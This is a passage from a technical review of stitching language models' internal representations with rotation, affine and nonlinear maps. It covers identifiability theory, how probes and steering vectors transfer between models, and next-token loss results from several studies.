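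A few high-variance dimensions can dominate a squared error. Suppose that 4,095 dimensions have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 4,095. A map that perfectly predicts the outlier and nothing else explains 50% of the variance, and so does a map that perfectly predicts everything except the outlier. The two maps have the same reconstruction score but would probably have very different next-token losses.

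A rotation is affected most, because its constraint ties all dimensions together. Suppose the source has the variances just described and the receiver is identical except that its outlier has a variance of 400. The best single scale is 0.66, which makes the outlier about twice as long as it should be and shrinks every other dimension by a third. The scaled rotation explains 78% of the variance, although the other 4,095 dimensions matched perfectly before scaling.

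Least squares without a penalty fits each output coordinate separately, so an outlier dimension in the receiver distorts the score but not the fit of the other coordinates. With a ridge penalty, outliers can affect the whole fit in two ways. If the experimenter scales $\lambda$ to the source's average variance, a source outlier raises the penalty on all the ordinary directions. If the experimenter picks $\lambda$ by total error, the receiver's outlier determines the choice. In an MLP or an autoencoder, the outputs share hidden units and one loss, so a few large dimensions can dominate the gradient.

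The usual way to stop high-variance dimensions from dominating the loss is to subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation before fitting, then undo this standardisation at the output. Kotama and colleagues did this separately for every layer of both models. Standardising makes every dimension count equally in the loss, including any that the receiver's later layers don't use. Whitening also removes correlations between dimensions, but it can amplify noise.

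Standardising also means that a fitted rotation stretches some dimensions of the original vectors and shrinks others. It acts on them as $D_B R D_A^{-1}$, where $R$ is the rotation and $D_A$ and $D_B$ are now diagonal matrices of the two models' standard deviations. Two experimenters who both report joining models with a rotation may therefore have fitted maps with different amounts of freedom.

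## What does each kind of map say about a shared geometry?

When a stitch fits well, the two models share whatever that kind of map preserves. A rotation preserves the most and a nonlinear map the least, so a good fit with a rotation is stronger evidence of similarity than a good fit with a nonlinear map. Researchers disagree, though, about whether the extra properties that a rotation preserves mean anything inside a language model.

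### What each map preserves

A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so every vector keeps its nearest neighbours, even if the map also scales all vectors by the same factor. A shift also preserves distances, but it changes the cosine similarity between raw vectors, which depends on the origin. Comparing angles between models therefore requires centring the vectors first.

An invertible affine map keeps straight lines straight, parallel lines parallel and midpoints in the middle. It also keeps linear readability. If a probe with weights $w$ gives the vector $x$ the score $w^\top x$, then the probe $W^{-\top}w$ (the inverse transpose of the map, applied to $w$) gives the converted vector the same score:

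$$(W^{-\top}w)^\top (Wx) = w^\top x .$$

An affine map can change a point's nearest neighbour. For example, $(0,2)$ is nearer to the origin than $(3,0)$ is, but doubling the second coordinate moves $(0,2)$ to $(0,4)$, which is farther from the origin than $(3,0)$.

An invertible nonlinear map preserves only the information in a vector. Some function can recover the original vector, but that function may have to be nonlinear too. For example, the map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_1,\; x_2 + x_1^2)$ is invertible because one can subtract $x_1^2$ from the second coordinate. Suppose only the middle point of $(-1,-0.5)$, $(0,0.5)$ and $(1,-0.5)$ has some property. The line $x_2=0$ separates it from the other two. The map sends the three points to $(-1,0.5)$, $(0,0.5)$ and $(1,0.5)$, which lie on one line with the middle point between the others, so no linear probe can separate it from them.

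| Map that fits exactly | What the two models share | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without one scale | Angles, nearest neighbours, relative distances | Orientation and overall size |
| Invertible affine map | Straight lines, parallel differences, everything a linear probe can read | Angles, neighbours, relative sizes of features |
| Invertible nonlinear map | Information | Whether a linear probe can read a given property |

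A fitted stitch is only approximate, and it may drop directions when the models have different widths. It therefore preserves structure only in the directions it keeps, and only to the accuracy of the fit.

Whitening changes which angles a rotation preserves. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) whitened a model's final-layer states and its input embeddings, then fitted a rotation from one to the other so that copies of the model could pass each other hidden states instead of text. Their rotation preserves the angles between the whitened vectors.

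If one model's vectors are an invertible affine function of another's, with matrix $W$, then whitening both sets leaves them related by a rotation. The covariances satisfy $C_B = W C_A W^\top$, so the map between the whitened sets is $C_B^{-1/2} W C_A^{1/2}$, and this matrix times its transpose is the identity. Invertible affine maps therefore preserve whitened angles even when they distort ordinary ones. Someone who thinks that only linear structure matters can still use a rotation as a test if they whiten both models first.

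### The case for linear equivalence

On one view, an invertible linear map is the right standard of sameness, because next-token training cannot distinguish two models that differ by one. The main theoretical support comes from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Their theorem covers any model that scores outputs by a dot product followed by a softmax, which includes GPT-style language models. Let $h(x)$ be the model's state just before its last linear layer, after reading the context $x$, and let $u_t$ be the unembedding vector of token $t$, the row of the last layer that scores that token. Then

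$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(h(x)^\top u_t\big)}{\sum_s \exp\big(h(x)^\top u_s\big)} .$$

Suppose two models $A$ and $B$ of the same width $d$ give the same next-token probabilities as each other in every context. The proof has three steps.

1. For two tokens $s$ and $t$, the ratio $p(s\mid x)/p(t\mid x)$ is the same in both models. The sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives $h_A(x)^\top(u^A_s-u^A_t) = h_B(x)^\top(u^B_s-u^B_t)$.
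2. Choose $d$ pairs of tokens and make the differences in their unembedding vectors the columns of two square matrices, $L_A$ and $L_B$. The $d$ equations become $L_A^\top h_A(x) = L_B^\top h_B(x)$.
3. If both matrices are invertible, then $h_B(x) = W h_A(x)$ with $W = (L_B^\top)^{-1}L_A^\top$. The same $W$ works for every context, because neither matrix depends on $x$.

The third step works only if the differences span all $d$ dimensions, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Meeting this condition requires at least $d+1$ tokens, and language model vocabularies are usually many times larger.

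If the final states change by $W$, differences between unembedding vectors must change by $W^{-\top}$ to keep the dot products equal. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every final state and halving the first coordinate of every unembedding vector would change the angles between final states but leave every prediction, and so the next-token loss, exactly the same. Other training objectives can constrain the geometry more. Murphy and Brostow cite work showing that contrastive objectives, which train a model to match related pairs of inputs, determine representations up to a rotation.

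The theorem applies to the final state, and stitches usually cut earlier. For earlier layers, the argument rests on changes of basis. A layer that reads the stream through a matrix $K$ computes $Kh$, and

$$Kh = (KW^{-1})(Wh),$$

so a model whose stream is $Wh$ could do the same computation with $KW^{-1}$ as its reading matrix. If every later layer reads and writes linearly, any invertible $W$ can disappear into the weights. In Murphy and Brostow's notation, each word's J-lens vector $v$ then becomes $W^{-\top}v$, and a change $\delta$ to the stream becomes $W\delta$. Their dot product, which measures how much the change promotes the word, is the same as before. On this view, an affine stitch is the fair test of a shared representation, and a rotation that does worse may only have run into two arbitrary choices of basis.

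Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem with canonical correlations, which are all 1 if the linear relation is exact. In a simulation, they trained two small networks with different random starts to assign points in a plane to 18 classes. The average correlation between the networks' two-dimensional representations rose to its maximum during training. In a self-supervised image model, the correlation between independently trained copies rose with the amount of training data and the number of hidden units (64 to 8,192). They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, and the final hidden layers correlated much more strongly across sizes than three earlier layers did.

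The GPT-2 result fits the theorem, but the theorem does not strictly cover it, because the four models differ in width and do not make identical predictions. Canonical correlation is unchanged by any invertible linear map, so it cannot show whether the angles agree. The correlations were also weaker in the earlier layers, where models would normally be stitched.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed the requirements of equal width and diversity. A prediction depends only on the dot products between the final state and the differences between unembedding vectors, so any part of the state that doesn't change those products has no effect. Marconato and colleagues call the number of remaining dimensions the model's effective complexity. They prove that two models make the same predictions if and only if they have the same effective complexity and an invertible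 linear map connects the parts that affect predictions. The other parts can differ in any way. If a model's unembedding differences span only the first two of three dimensions, for example, the third coordinate of its final state could be any function of the context, including a nonlinear one.

Within the part that counts, some linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. For example, suppose a text is followed by a question, such as "Is the text written in English?". In some models, as far as the answer tokens are concerned, the state after the question is an affine function of the state after the text alone. A linear probe on the text's state can then recover the probabilities that the model would give to "yes" and "no". If one model has this property, so does every model with the same predictions, as long as the relevant directions lie in the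 part that counts. Outside that part, models with the same predictions can have different linear properties. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model and not in another.

Marconato and colleagues also explain why trained models do not quite meet the assumptions. A fixed width limits which probabilities a model can express. The softmax gives every token sequence nonzero probability, while many sequences never occur in real text, so no model of this form can match the true distribution exactly. The theorem also assumes that the models share a vocabulary, and they only conjecture that it extends to the tokens two different vocabularies have in common. Because the theorem covers models with identical predictions, applying it to models that only have similar losses takes a further assumption.

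### The case that angles are real

The change-of-basis argument assumes that layers read the stream linearly, but in most current language models each layer first passes the stream through RMSNorm or LayerNorm, which is nonlinear. Murphy and Brostow show that this normalization rules out nearly every change of basis except a rotation.

RMSNorm rescales each vector to a fixed length:

$$n(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

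It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, but that is a linear operation and can be counted as part of the matrix that reads the result. Suppose someone replaces the stream $h$ by $Wh$ and wants to hide the change in the weights. They need a matrix $K$ such that

$$n(Wh) = K\,n(h)\quad\text{for every } h \neq 0,$$

because the next read could then undo $K$. The argument that $W$ must be a scaled rotation runs as follows.

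1. Write out both sides and cancel $\sqrt d$, which gives $Wh/\lVert Wh\rVert = Kh/\lVert h\rVert$.
2. Multiply both sides by $W^{-1}$ and by $\lVert h\rVert$, which gives $W^{-1}Kh = \dfrac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert Wh\rVert}\,h$. The matrix $W^{-1}K$ therefore sends every vector to a multiple of itself.
3. That multiple must be the same for all vectors. If two independent vectors $a$ and $b$ had different multiples, the matrix would send $a+b$ to a vector that is not a multiple of $a+b$.
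4. Call the common multiple $\mu$. Then $\lVert Wh\rVert = \lVert h\rVert/\mu$ for every $h$, so $W$ changes all lengths by the same factor.
5. A matrix with this property is $cQ$, where $c=1/\mu$ and $Q$ is orthogonal. Conversely, any such matrix works, since $n(cQh) = Q\,n(h)$.

A two-dimensional example shows how a stretch fails. Let $W$ double the first coordinate. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ keep their directions, so their normalised versions do not change, and the only matrix $K$ that fits both is the identity. But the normalised version of $(1,1)$ becomes about $(1.26, 0.63)$, while the identity leaves it at $(1,1)$. Normalisation rescales each stretched vector by its own factor, which no single matrix can reproduce.

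LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates before rescaling it, so $W$ may also add any multiple of the all-ones vector, with the multiple depending linearly on $h$. This added component doesn't affect what the layers compute, and J-lens vectors contain none of it. To compare the angles that matter to a LayerNorm model, one can first subtract each residual vector's coordinate mean.

The changes of basis that a network allows depend on its nonlinearities. Murphy and Brostow analyse a video classifier that has no RMSNorm and applies a ReLU after each residual addition. There, a change of basis can only reorder the channels and multiply each by its own positive factor. These factors are arbitrary, so ordinary angles in that network's stream are not meaningful until one removes the scales, for instance by whitening. In a transformer with RMSNorm, rescaling individual coordinates changes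 what the network computes unless every factor has the same magnitude, even if the weights that read the stream adjust for the rescaling.

### Why fixed angles do not put two models a rotation apart

The normalisation argument compares one model with a relabelled copy of itself. If the copy's stream is $Wh$, and all its layers do the same computation through adjusted weights, then $W$ must be a scaled rotation. Two separately trained models need not be relabelled copies. They can use different features, give the same feature different strengths, or place two features at different angles, even though the angles are a fixed property of each model. The argument also covers only changes that a linear read can undo. Later layers with quite different weights might compute the same predictions from a sheared stream.

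The Gram matrix of a set of vectors lists the dot product of every pair. Two centred sets differ by a scaled rotation exactly when their Gram matrices are proportional. Murphy and Brostow find that the Gram matrices of different language models are only roughly proportional. For late-layer J-lens vectors, a similarity score that would be 1 for an exact rotation averaged 0.77, compared with 0.40 when they shuffled the words. They conjecture, but do not test, that models trained on the same world learn the same relations among concepts, which would make their Gram matrices agree.

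They tested whether normalisation explains why rotations steer nearly as well as the best linear map in their experiments. They trained a small image classifier twice with LayerNorm and twice with Dynamic Tanh, a function that acts on each coordinate separately. If normalisation were the reason, replacing LayerNorm with Dynamic Tanh should have lowered the ratio of a rotation's steering effect to that of the best linear map. Instead, the ratio rose by 0.10 for transfers from language models into the classifier, and by 0.03, within the margin of error, for transfers in the other direction. But Dynamic Tanh allows only changes of basis that reorder the coordinates, flip their signs and scale them all by the same factor. These are also scaled rotations, so the experiment cannot rule out that a restriction of this kind matters.

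At the final layer, the two arguments together would force a rotation if two RMSNorm models of equal width made exactly the same predictions. Count the learned gains as part of the unembedding, so that every final state has length $\sqrt d$. The identifiability theorem gives $h_B(x) = W h_A(x)$. Since both states have the same length,

$$h_A(x)^\top (W^\top W - I)\,h_A(x) = 0$$

for every context $x$. The symmetric matrix $W^\top W - I$ has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries. If the contexts supply that many independent equations, about 8.4 million at a width of 4,096, every entry must be zero and $W$ is orthogonal. Linear identifiability is therefore weaker than what a normalised model's predictions can determine, at least in this idealised case. It is no help for real stitches, because different models' predictions differ and because the theorem does not cover the middle layers, where stitches usually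 cut.

### How steering vectors and probes move between models

A steering vector and a probe transfer between two models in the same way if the map is a scaled rotation, but they generally transfer differently under any other affine map.

Let $W_{A\to B}$ and $b$ be the matrix and shift of an affine stitch from source to receiver, so that $h_B \approx W_{A\to B}h_A + b$. A steering vector $\delta$ is a change to the stream. Adding it to the source's vector changes the converted vector by

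$$W_{A\to B}(h_A+\delta) + b - (W_{A\to B}h_A+b) = W_{A\to B}\,\delta ,$$

so steering vectors move by the forward map, and the shift drops out.

A probe turns the source's vector into a score, $w^\top h_A$. To get the same score from the receiver's vector, first convert that vector back into the source's space with a reverse stitch, $h_A \approx W_{B\to A}h_B + b'$. Then

$$w^\top h_A \approx (W_{B\to A}^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top b' ,$$

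so probes move by the transpose of the reverse map. The last term adds the same constant to every score, which moves the threshold but doesn't change how well the probe ranks examples.

If the reverse map is the exact inverse of the forward map, the probe law becomes $W^{-\top}w$. Unembedding vectors and J-lens vectors move the same way, as expected, since they are also scoring vectors. For $W = cQ$ with $Q$ orthogonal, $W^{-\top} = Q/c$, so the probe law and the forward map give the same direction and differ only in length. For other maps, the directions can be far apart. For example, if $W$ doubles the first coordinate and the probe and steering vector are both $(1,1)$, the steering vector becomes $(2,1)$ and the probe becomes $(0.5,1)$, which are 37 degrees apart. A source vector $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes $(2x_1,x_2)$, and the new probe still scores it $x_1+x_2$. Moving the probe by the forward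 map instead would give a score of $4x_1+x_2$, which depends mostly on the first coordinate.

Chen and colleagues used both laws with their affine stitches. They built sparse probes in one Pythia model from the activations of 1 to 50 sparse-autoencoder features, transferred them to a larger Pythia model, and tested them on eight two-class datasets. They tested steering vectors on a pair of Gemma models, so we cannot tell from their results whether probes or steering vectors transfer better.

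### A test of the two laws

Sadeghi and Becker made that comparison in November 2026, with probes and steering vectors for the same concepts in the same models. They used LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, chose a layer a little before the middle of each, and transferred directions between every ordered pair. They fitted the maps by ridge regression on the last-token states of 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, without using any concept data. The two main concepts were truthfulness, from question-and-answer pairs, and sentiment, from Yelp reviews, which gives twelve cases across the six ordered pairs.

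Their steering vector was the mean difference, the average state over positive examples minus the average over negative ones. Their probe corrected the mean difference for how much states vary within each class, which gave less weight to noisy directions. The two directions are quite different even within one model. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. Gemma's mean difference steered the model even though it was almost useless as a probe. It ranked a random positive example above a random negative one only 60% of the time for truthfulness and 63% for sentiment, where chance is 50%.

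Sadeghi and Becker scored a transferred probe by the share of the receiver's own above-chance probing performance that it kept, and a transferred steering vector by its effect relative to that of the receiver's own mean difference. For truthfulness, the effect was the change in the log-likelihood margin between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". They compared steering vectors at strengths that equally disturbed the receiver's next-token predictions on neutral sentences. They did not run a stitched model or measure its next-token loss.

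Probes moved by their own law kept 81–91% of the receiver's performance in all twelve cases. Steering vectors moved by theirs kept 44–93% of the effect, less than the probes in eleven of the twelve cases. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes by the forward map instead, most got worse, and in Gemma their performance collapsed. The table gives the share of probing performance kept and includes a rotation for comparison.

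| Receiver | Probe law | Forward map (wrong law) | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA or Qwen, both concepts (8 cases) | 0.81–0.91 | 0.62–0.87 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Gemma, truthfulness (2 cases) | 0.88–0.89 | 0.10 | 0.89–0.90 |
| Gemma, sentiment (2 cases) | 0.86–0.91 | −0.10 and 0.17 | 0.57 and 0.76 |

Steering vectors also did worse under the wrong law in all twelve cases. The contrast was largest for mean-difference vectors from Gemma, which had 62–81% of the effect of the receiver's own vector when moved by the forward map, but only −13% to 7% when moved by the probe law.

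Gemma's large, uninformative variation probably explains the collapse. The forward map turns a source direction into the change in Gemma's state that typically accompanies it, and much of that change lies along directions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Such a vector can still work as a push, because part of it moves the concept, but its score as a probe is mostly noise. The probe law avoids this by using the readings of Gemma's state that best reproduce the source's score.

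The fitted maps were not scaled rotations; if they had been, the wrong law would have worked as well as the right one. This doesn't settle whether the models' geometries differ, because the shrinkage in ridge regression can by itself make a fitted map differ from a rotation. The rotation column is more direct evidence about geometry. A rotation fitted on the same neutral texts transferred probes about as well as the probe law in ten of the twelve cases, so in those cases the angles agreed closely enough for probing. The two exceptions were the transfers of sentiment into Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the rotation, so their study cannot show whether one rotation would have worked for both probing and steering.

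The advantage of probes over steering vectors is less certain than the failure of the wrong laws. Probing performance is close to its ceiling in all three models, which makes losses look small. When performance is measured by how many standard deviations separate the two classes, which has no ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65–79% and beat the steering vectors in nine of the twelve cases instead of eleven. The maps also explained less of the variance on the concept texts (13–47%) than on the neutral ones (48–70%), so part of the steering loss may come from the maps and not from the models. The twelve cases reuse three models and are not independent. The same pattern appeared for a third concept, whether the model had a correct answer within reach. Probes kept 89–96% of their performance there, and steering vectors kept 30–79% of their effect.

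A transferred steering vector can also work without resembling the receiver's own. For sentiment, the vectors carried into Gemma from LLaMA and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, no better than vectors made from shuffled labels. They still produced 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own vector. The mismatch was in directions that carry no sentiment, which make up most of the length of Gemma's mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker corrected both models' vectors for variation within each class, the similarity rose to 0.50 for LLaMA and 0.64 for Qwen.

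## How much next-token loss does an affine stitch leave?

In the fullest measurements, Chen and colleagues tested six stitches between language models of the same family and found that the stitched model's next-token loss was 0.2 to 0.9 nats above the receiver's. How much of this a better stitch could recover depends on the model pair and the reference loss. With the source model's loss as the reference, an affine stitch from GPT-2 Small into GPT-2 Medium leaves almost nothing to recover, while one from Gemma 2 2B into Gemma 2 9B leaves about 0.8 nats.

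### Layers, data and objective

Each pair has a smaller and a larger model that share a tokenizer: Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Chen and colleagues cut the smaller model halfway up for Pythia (after 3 of 6 layers) and GPT-2 (after 6 of 12). For Gemma they cut it about three-quarters of the way up (after 20 of 26), the depth they wanted for their steering experiments.

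To find the matching layer in the larger model, they used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) on a small sample of tokens. SVCCA discards the directions along which each model's vectors vary least, then averages the canonical correlations between what remains. Canonical correlations ignore variance, so without the first step a direction that is mostly noise would count as much as any other. The score was highest after 4 of 12 layers in Pythia-160m, 10 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium and 33 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B.

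A high SVCCA score means that a linear map can predict each layer's vectors well from the other's, which an affine stitch needs. But SVCCA doesn't measure how the receiver's later layers use those vectors. The paper reports losses for only one cut per pair, so a cut at another layer might have given a lower loss.

Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, and measured next-token loss on the following 1,000 samples. Each sample was 512 tokens long, or 128 for Gemma to reduce computation.

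They tested several values of $\alpha$, the strength of the penalty that pushes the two maps to invert each other. For each value, they measured the next-token losses of the upward stitch, the downward stitch and the round trips, along with the loss increase caused by a transferred sparse autoencoder. They found that the penalty helped, and chose $\alpha=1$ as a good balance among these measures. This is some evidence that the map with the smallest squared error does not have the smallest next-token loss. But the penalty directly targets the round trips, and a value chosen to balance several measures may not be the best one for a one-way stitch.

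### The losses in both directions

The table gives the losses in nats. The last column is the one that Chen and colleagues reported.

| Stitch | Source alone | Receiver alone | Stitched | Above source | Above receiver | Above receiver, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m → 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 27 |
| Pythia-160m → 70m | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 | 1.07 | 0.61 | 17 |
| GPT-2 Small → Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 11 |
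| GPT-2 Medium → Small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 39 |
| Gemma 2 9B → 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 8.3 |

Every stitched model had a higher loss than both of the models it came from. The stitch from GPT-2 Small to Medium came close to the weaker model, with a loss of 3.08 compared with Small's 3.07, but the other five had losses 0.21 to 0.76 nats above the weaker model's. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker model is the bottleneck therefore fits only the Small to Medium stitch. A 39% higher loss is also not a modest change, since the stitched Gemma model has a perplexity of about 27, compared with 12 for the 2B model and 11 for the 9B model.

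The choice of reference matters much more for one pair than for the other. Suppose that a nonlinear stitch lowered the loss by 0.1 nats in each of the two upward cases:

- From GPT-2 Small to Medium, it would close 32% of the gap to the receiver, but the gap to the source is only 0.01 nats, so it would close that gap ten times over.
- From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, it would close 11% of the gap to the receiver and 13% of the gap to the source.

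So for GPT-2, a nonlinear stitch could do noticeably better than the affine one only if Medium's late layers made better use of Small's vectors than Small's own late layers do. The Gemma pair clearly has room for improvement. The 2B model's vector at the cut contains enough information to reach a loss of 2.52, since the model's own last six layers do so. The affine stitch does not put that information in a form that the 9B model's last nine layers can use, so this is a good pair for trying a nonlinear stitch.

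However, the 0.76 nats can't be attributed to the affine restriction alone, because these maps minimise squared error plus a penalty instead of next-token loss. Nobody has reported the loss of an affine map trained on next-token loss for this pair. The comparison between the pairs is also uncontrolled, because the Gemma stitch had a later cut and shorter texts than the GPT-2 stitch. These differences don't necessarily make a stitch bad, since the downward Gemma stitch had the same cut and texts and the smallest gap to the receiver of all six.

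### Why round trips prove little

Chen and colleagues also converted vectors to the other model's space and straight back again, then let the original model finish the prediction.

| Pair | Smaller → larger → smaller | Above the smaller model | Larger → smaller → larger | Above the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 3.62 | 0.02 | 3.29 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | 3.07 | 0.00 | 2.81 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.53 | 0.01 | 2.66 | 0.30 |

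Mapping the smaller model's residual stream into the larger model's space and back adds almost no next-token loss. None of the larger model's layers run in this test, so the result shows that the downward map undoes the upward one, which the penalty rewards directly, but not that the two spaces match.

A meaningless pair of maps would also pass the round-trip test. Suppose the upward map copied GPT-2 Small's 768 coordinates into the first 768 of Medium's 1,024 and set the rest to zero, and the downward map copied them back. The round trip would recover Small's vectors exactly, so the loss would equal Small's, but Medium's layers could not use the vectors in between. The Gemma results also show that a low round-trip loss does not guarantee a low one-way loss. The round trip adds 0.01 nats to the 2B model's loss, while the one-way stitch into the 9B model has a loss 0.76 nats above the 2B model's.

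Round trips that start from the larger model are harder because the vectors must pass through a narrower space. They don't show that the spaces match either, since the two maps could compress and restore the larger model's vectors without using anything the smaller model had learned. But they do help explain the losses of the upward stitches.

An affine map from Gemma 2 2B can write to at most 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions, but this limit accounts for at most 0.30 of the 0.92 nats between the stitched model and the receiver. The round trip ends with the same upward map, so its vectors lie in the same restricted part of the 9B model's space, and the 9B model reaches a loss of 2.66 from there. By the same reasoning, the limit accounts for at most 0.04 of 0.31 nats for GPT-2 and 0.15 of 0.85 for Pythia. The rest of the gap comes from where the stitch puts the source's vectors within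 the part of the space it can reach.

### What a transferred sparse autoencoder loses

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the smaller model can run on the larger one if the downward map first converts the larger model's residual vector and the upward map converts the SAE's reconstruction back. Because both maps are affine, Chen and colleagues could fold them into the SAE's weights to get an SAE for the larger model without further training. For each SAE, they measured the unexplained variance and the rise in next-token loss (in nats) when its output replaced the model's residual vector.

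| SAE | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, transferred | Loss increase, original | Loss increase, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m → 160m | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 Small → Medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

For GPT-2, the rank limit that the stitch imposes on the transferred SAE accounts for a small part of the added next-token loss. Mapping Medium's vectors to Small's space and back adds only 0.04 nats, and the SAE adds 0.08 nats on Small, but the transferred SAE adds 0.96 nats.

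The likely reason is that the downward map keeps nearly everything Medium needs, but stores some of it in directions that Small does not use for its own features. The upward map can still read those directions, while an SAE that learned only Small's features discards them. For Gemma, the two increases in loss (0.30 and 0.50) sum to 0.80, close to the total of 0.85, although such increases need not add up.

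The transferred SAEs were still useful as a starting point for training. On the Pythia pair, an SAE initialized with the transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one trained from scratch, even counting the computation used to fit the stitch.

Chen and colleagues also asked which features transfer well. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and changing the content. They called a feature structural if it was active on all six versions and semantic otherwise. They then correlated each feature's estimated contribution to the next token across the two models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly.

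They suggest that the squared-error objective is responsible. Structural features are active more often, so they account for more of the variance, and preserving them reduces the squared error more. A rare feature can matter a great deal when it appears but still contribute little to the average squared error.

### Which languages survive the transfer

The language steering vectors fit the same explanation. The table covers seven of the twenty languages Chen and colleagues tested and shows how often Gemma answered in the intended language, out of 163 prompts that did not ask for a specific language. It compares each model's own steering vector with one transferred from the other model.

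| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| Latvian | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The transfers into the 2B model are the cleaner test, because that model's own vectors worked at least partly in all twenty languages. Six transferred vectors (German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese) produced the intended language at least 60% of the time. Seven others did so at most 2% of the time, although the model's own vectors for those languages succeeded 19–50% of the time. In the other direction, only the same six languages exceeded 50%. Transfer worked better for languages that appear more often in OpenWebText, the corpus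 used to fit the stitch.

The score can be misleading when the 9B model's own vector is a poor benchmark, as it was for French. That vector produced French only 9% of the time, while the vector from the 2B model did so 69% of the time. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese had the same pattern. Chen and colleagues cap the ratio of the two rates at 1, so all four languages count as perfect transfers.

Steering the models to follow formatting instructions worked less well. Chen and colleagues suspect the special tokens that mark chat turns, because the steering vectors came from the end of a chat prompt and the stitch's training text contained no such tokens.

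Probes showed a milder version of the same result. Without retraining, probes built on SAE features of Pythia-70m worked on Pythia-160m for most of eight classification datasets, but did poorly on those about code and language. Retraining them on the same features restored their accuracy, so the stitch had preserved the information, but in a form the original probes could not use.

### Linear stitches trained on next-token loss

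Before these measurements, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) had already fitted linear stitches between language models directly on next-token loss, in *Generalization from Starvation*, an earlier version of *Investigating Representation Universality*. They joined OPT models of different sizes (1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters) to each other, and did the same with Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion). They also joined Mistral-7B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has a different tokenizer. They trained the stitches on uncopyrighted text from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, and tested them on 2,000 held-out samples.

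The stitched models wrote fluent sentences, and Baek and colleagues describe their test loss as slightly worse than that of the original models. They report the losses only as curves, with the average loss of the two original models as the reference. The source's loss or the receiver's could also serve as the reference.

Their main addition is to test which layers can be stitched together. They found that the embedding layer was extremely hard to stitch to any other layer, that middle layers stitched reasonably well, and that losses rose again towards the end of the model. The two layers did not have to be at the same depth, and the output of Pythia-410M's first 16 layers could even feed Pythia-1.4B from its third layer onwards. This supports the suspicion that the layer SVCCA picks need not be the best one for next-token loss. It also shows that a trained linear stitch can work between layers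 at quite different depths, so a low loss does not prove that two layers do the same job.

In the master's thesis *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures* (University of Bologna, 2025–26), Tedeschini trained cross-family stitches on next-token loss and reported exact figures. The trained part was an affine layer between two frozen SAEs. It took feature activations from the source's SAE and passed its output to the decoder of the receiver's SAE. The source's SAE encoder contains a ReLU, so the full path from source to receiver is not affine.

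Because the models had different tokenizers, he kept only 32-token sequences that both tokenizers split in the same way. On such text, the losses were:

| Stitch | Source alone | Receiver alone | Stitched | Above source | Above receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-3B | 2.19 | 2.23 | 3.26 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3-8B → Gemma 2 2B | 2.19 | 2.42 | 3.27 | 1.09 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma 2 2B | 2.20 | 2.42 | 3.26 | 1.06 | 0.84 |

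These gaps are at or above the upper end of the range for Chen and colleagues' within-family stitches, even though the thesis's stitches were trained on the loss itself. The difference between families could explain this, but there are other possible causes. The sequences were very short, the frozen SAEs lose some information themselves, and the thesis tested only one cut per model.

Matching the tokens was essential. Stitches trained on unfiltered text had losses of 6.3 to 7.1 nats. Stitches trained on matched text had losses above 10 nats on text that the tokenizers split differently, not far below the 12 nats of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Tedeschini explains that when the tokens don't match, the stitch has to translate between the two models' concepts and correct for different token boundaries.

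### An affine stitch between a recurrent model and a transformer

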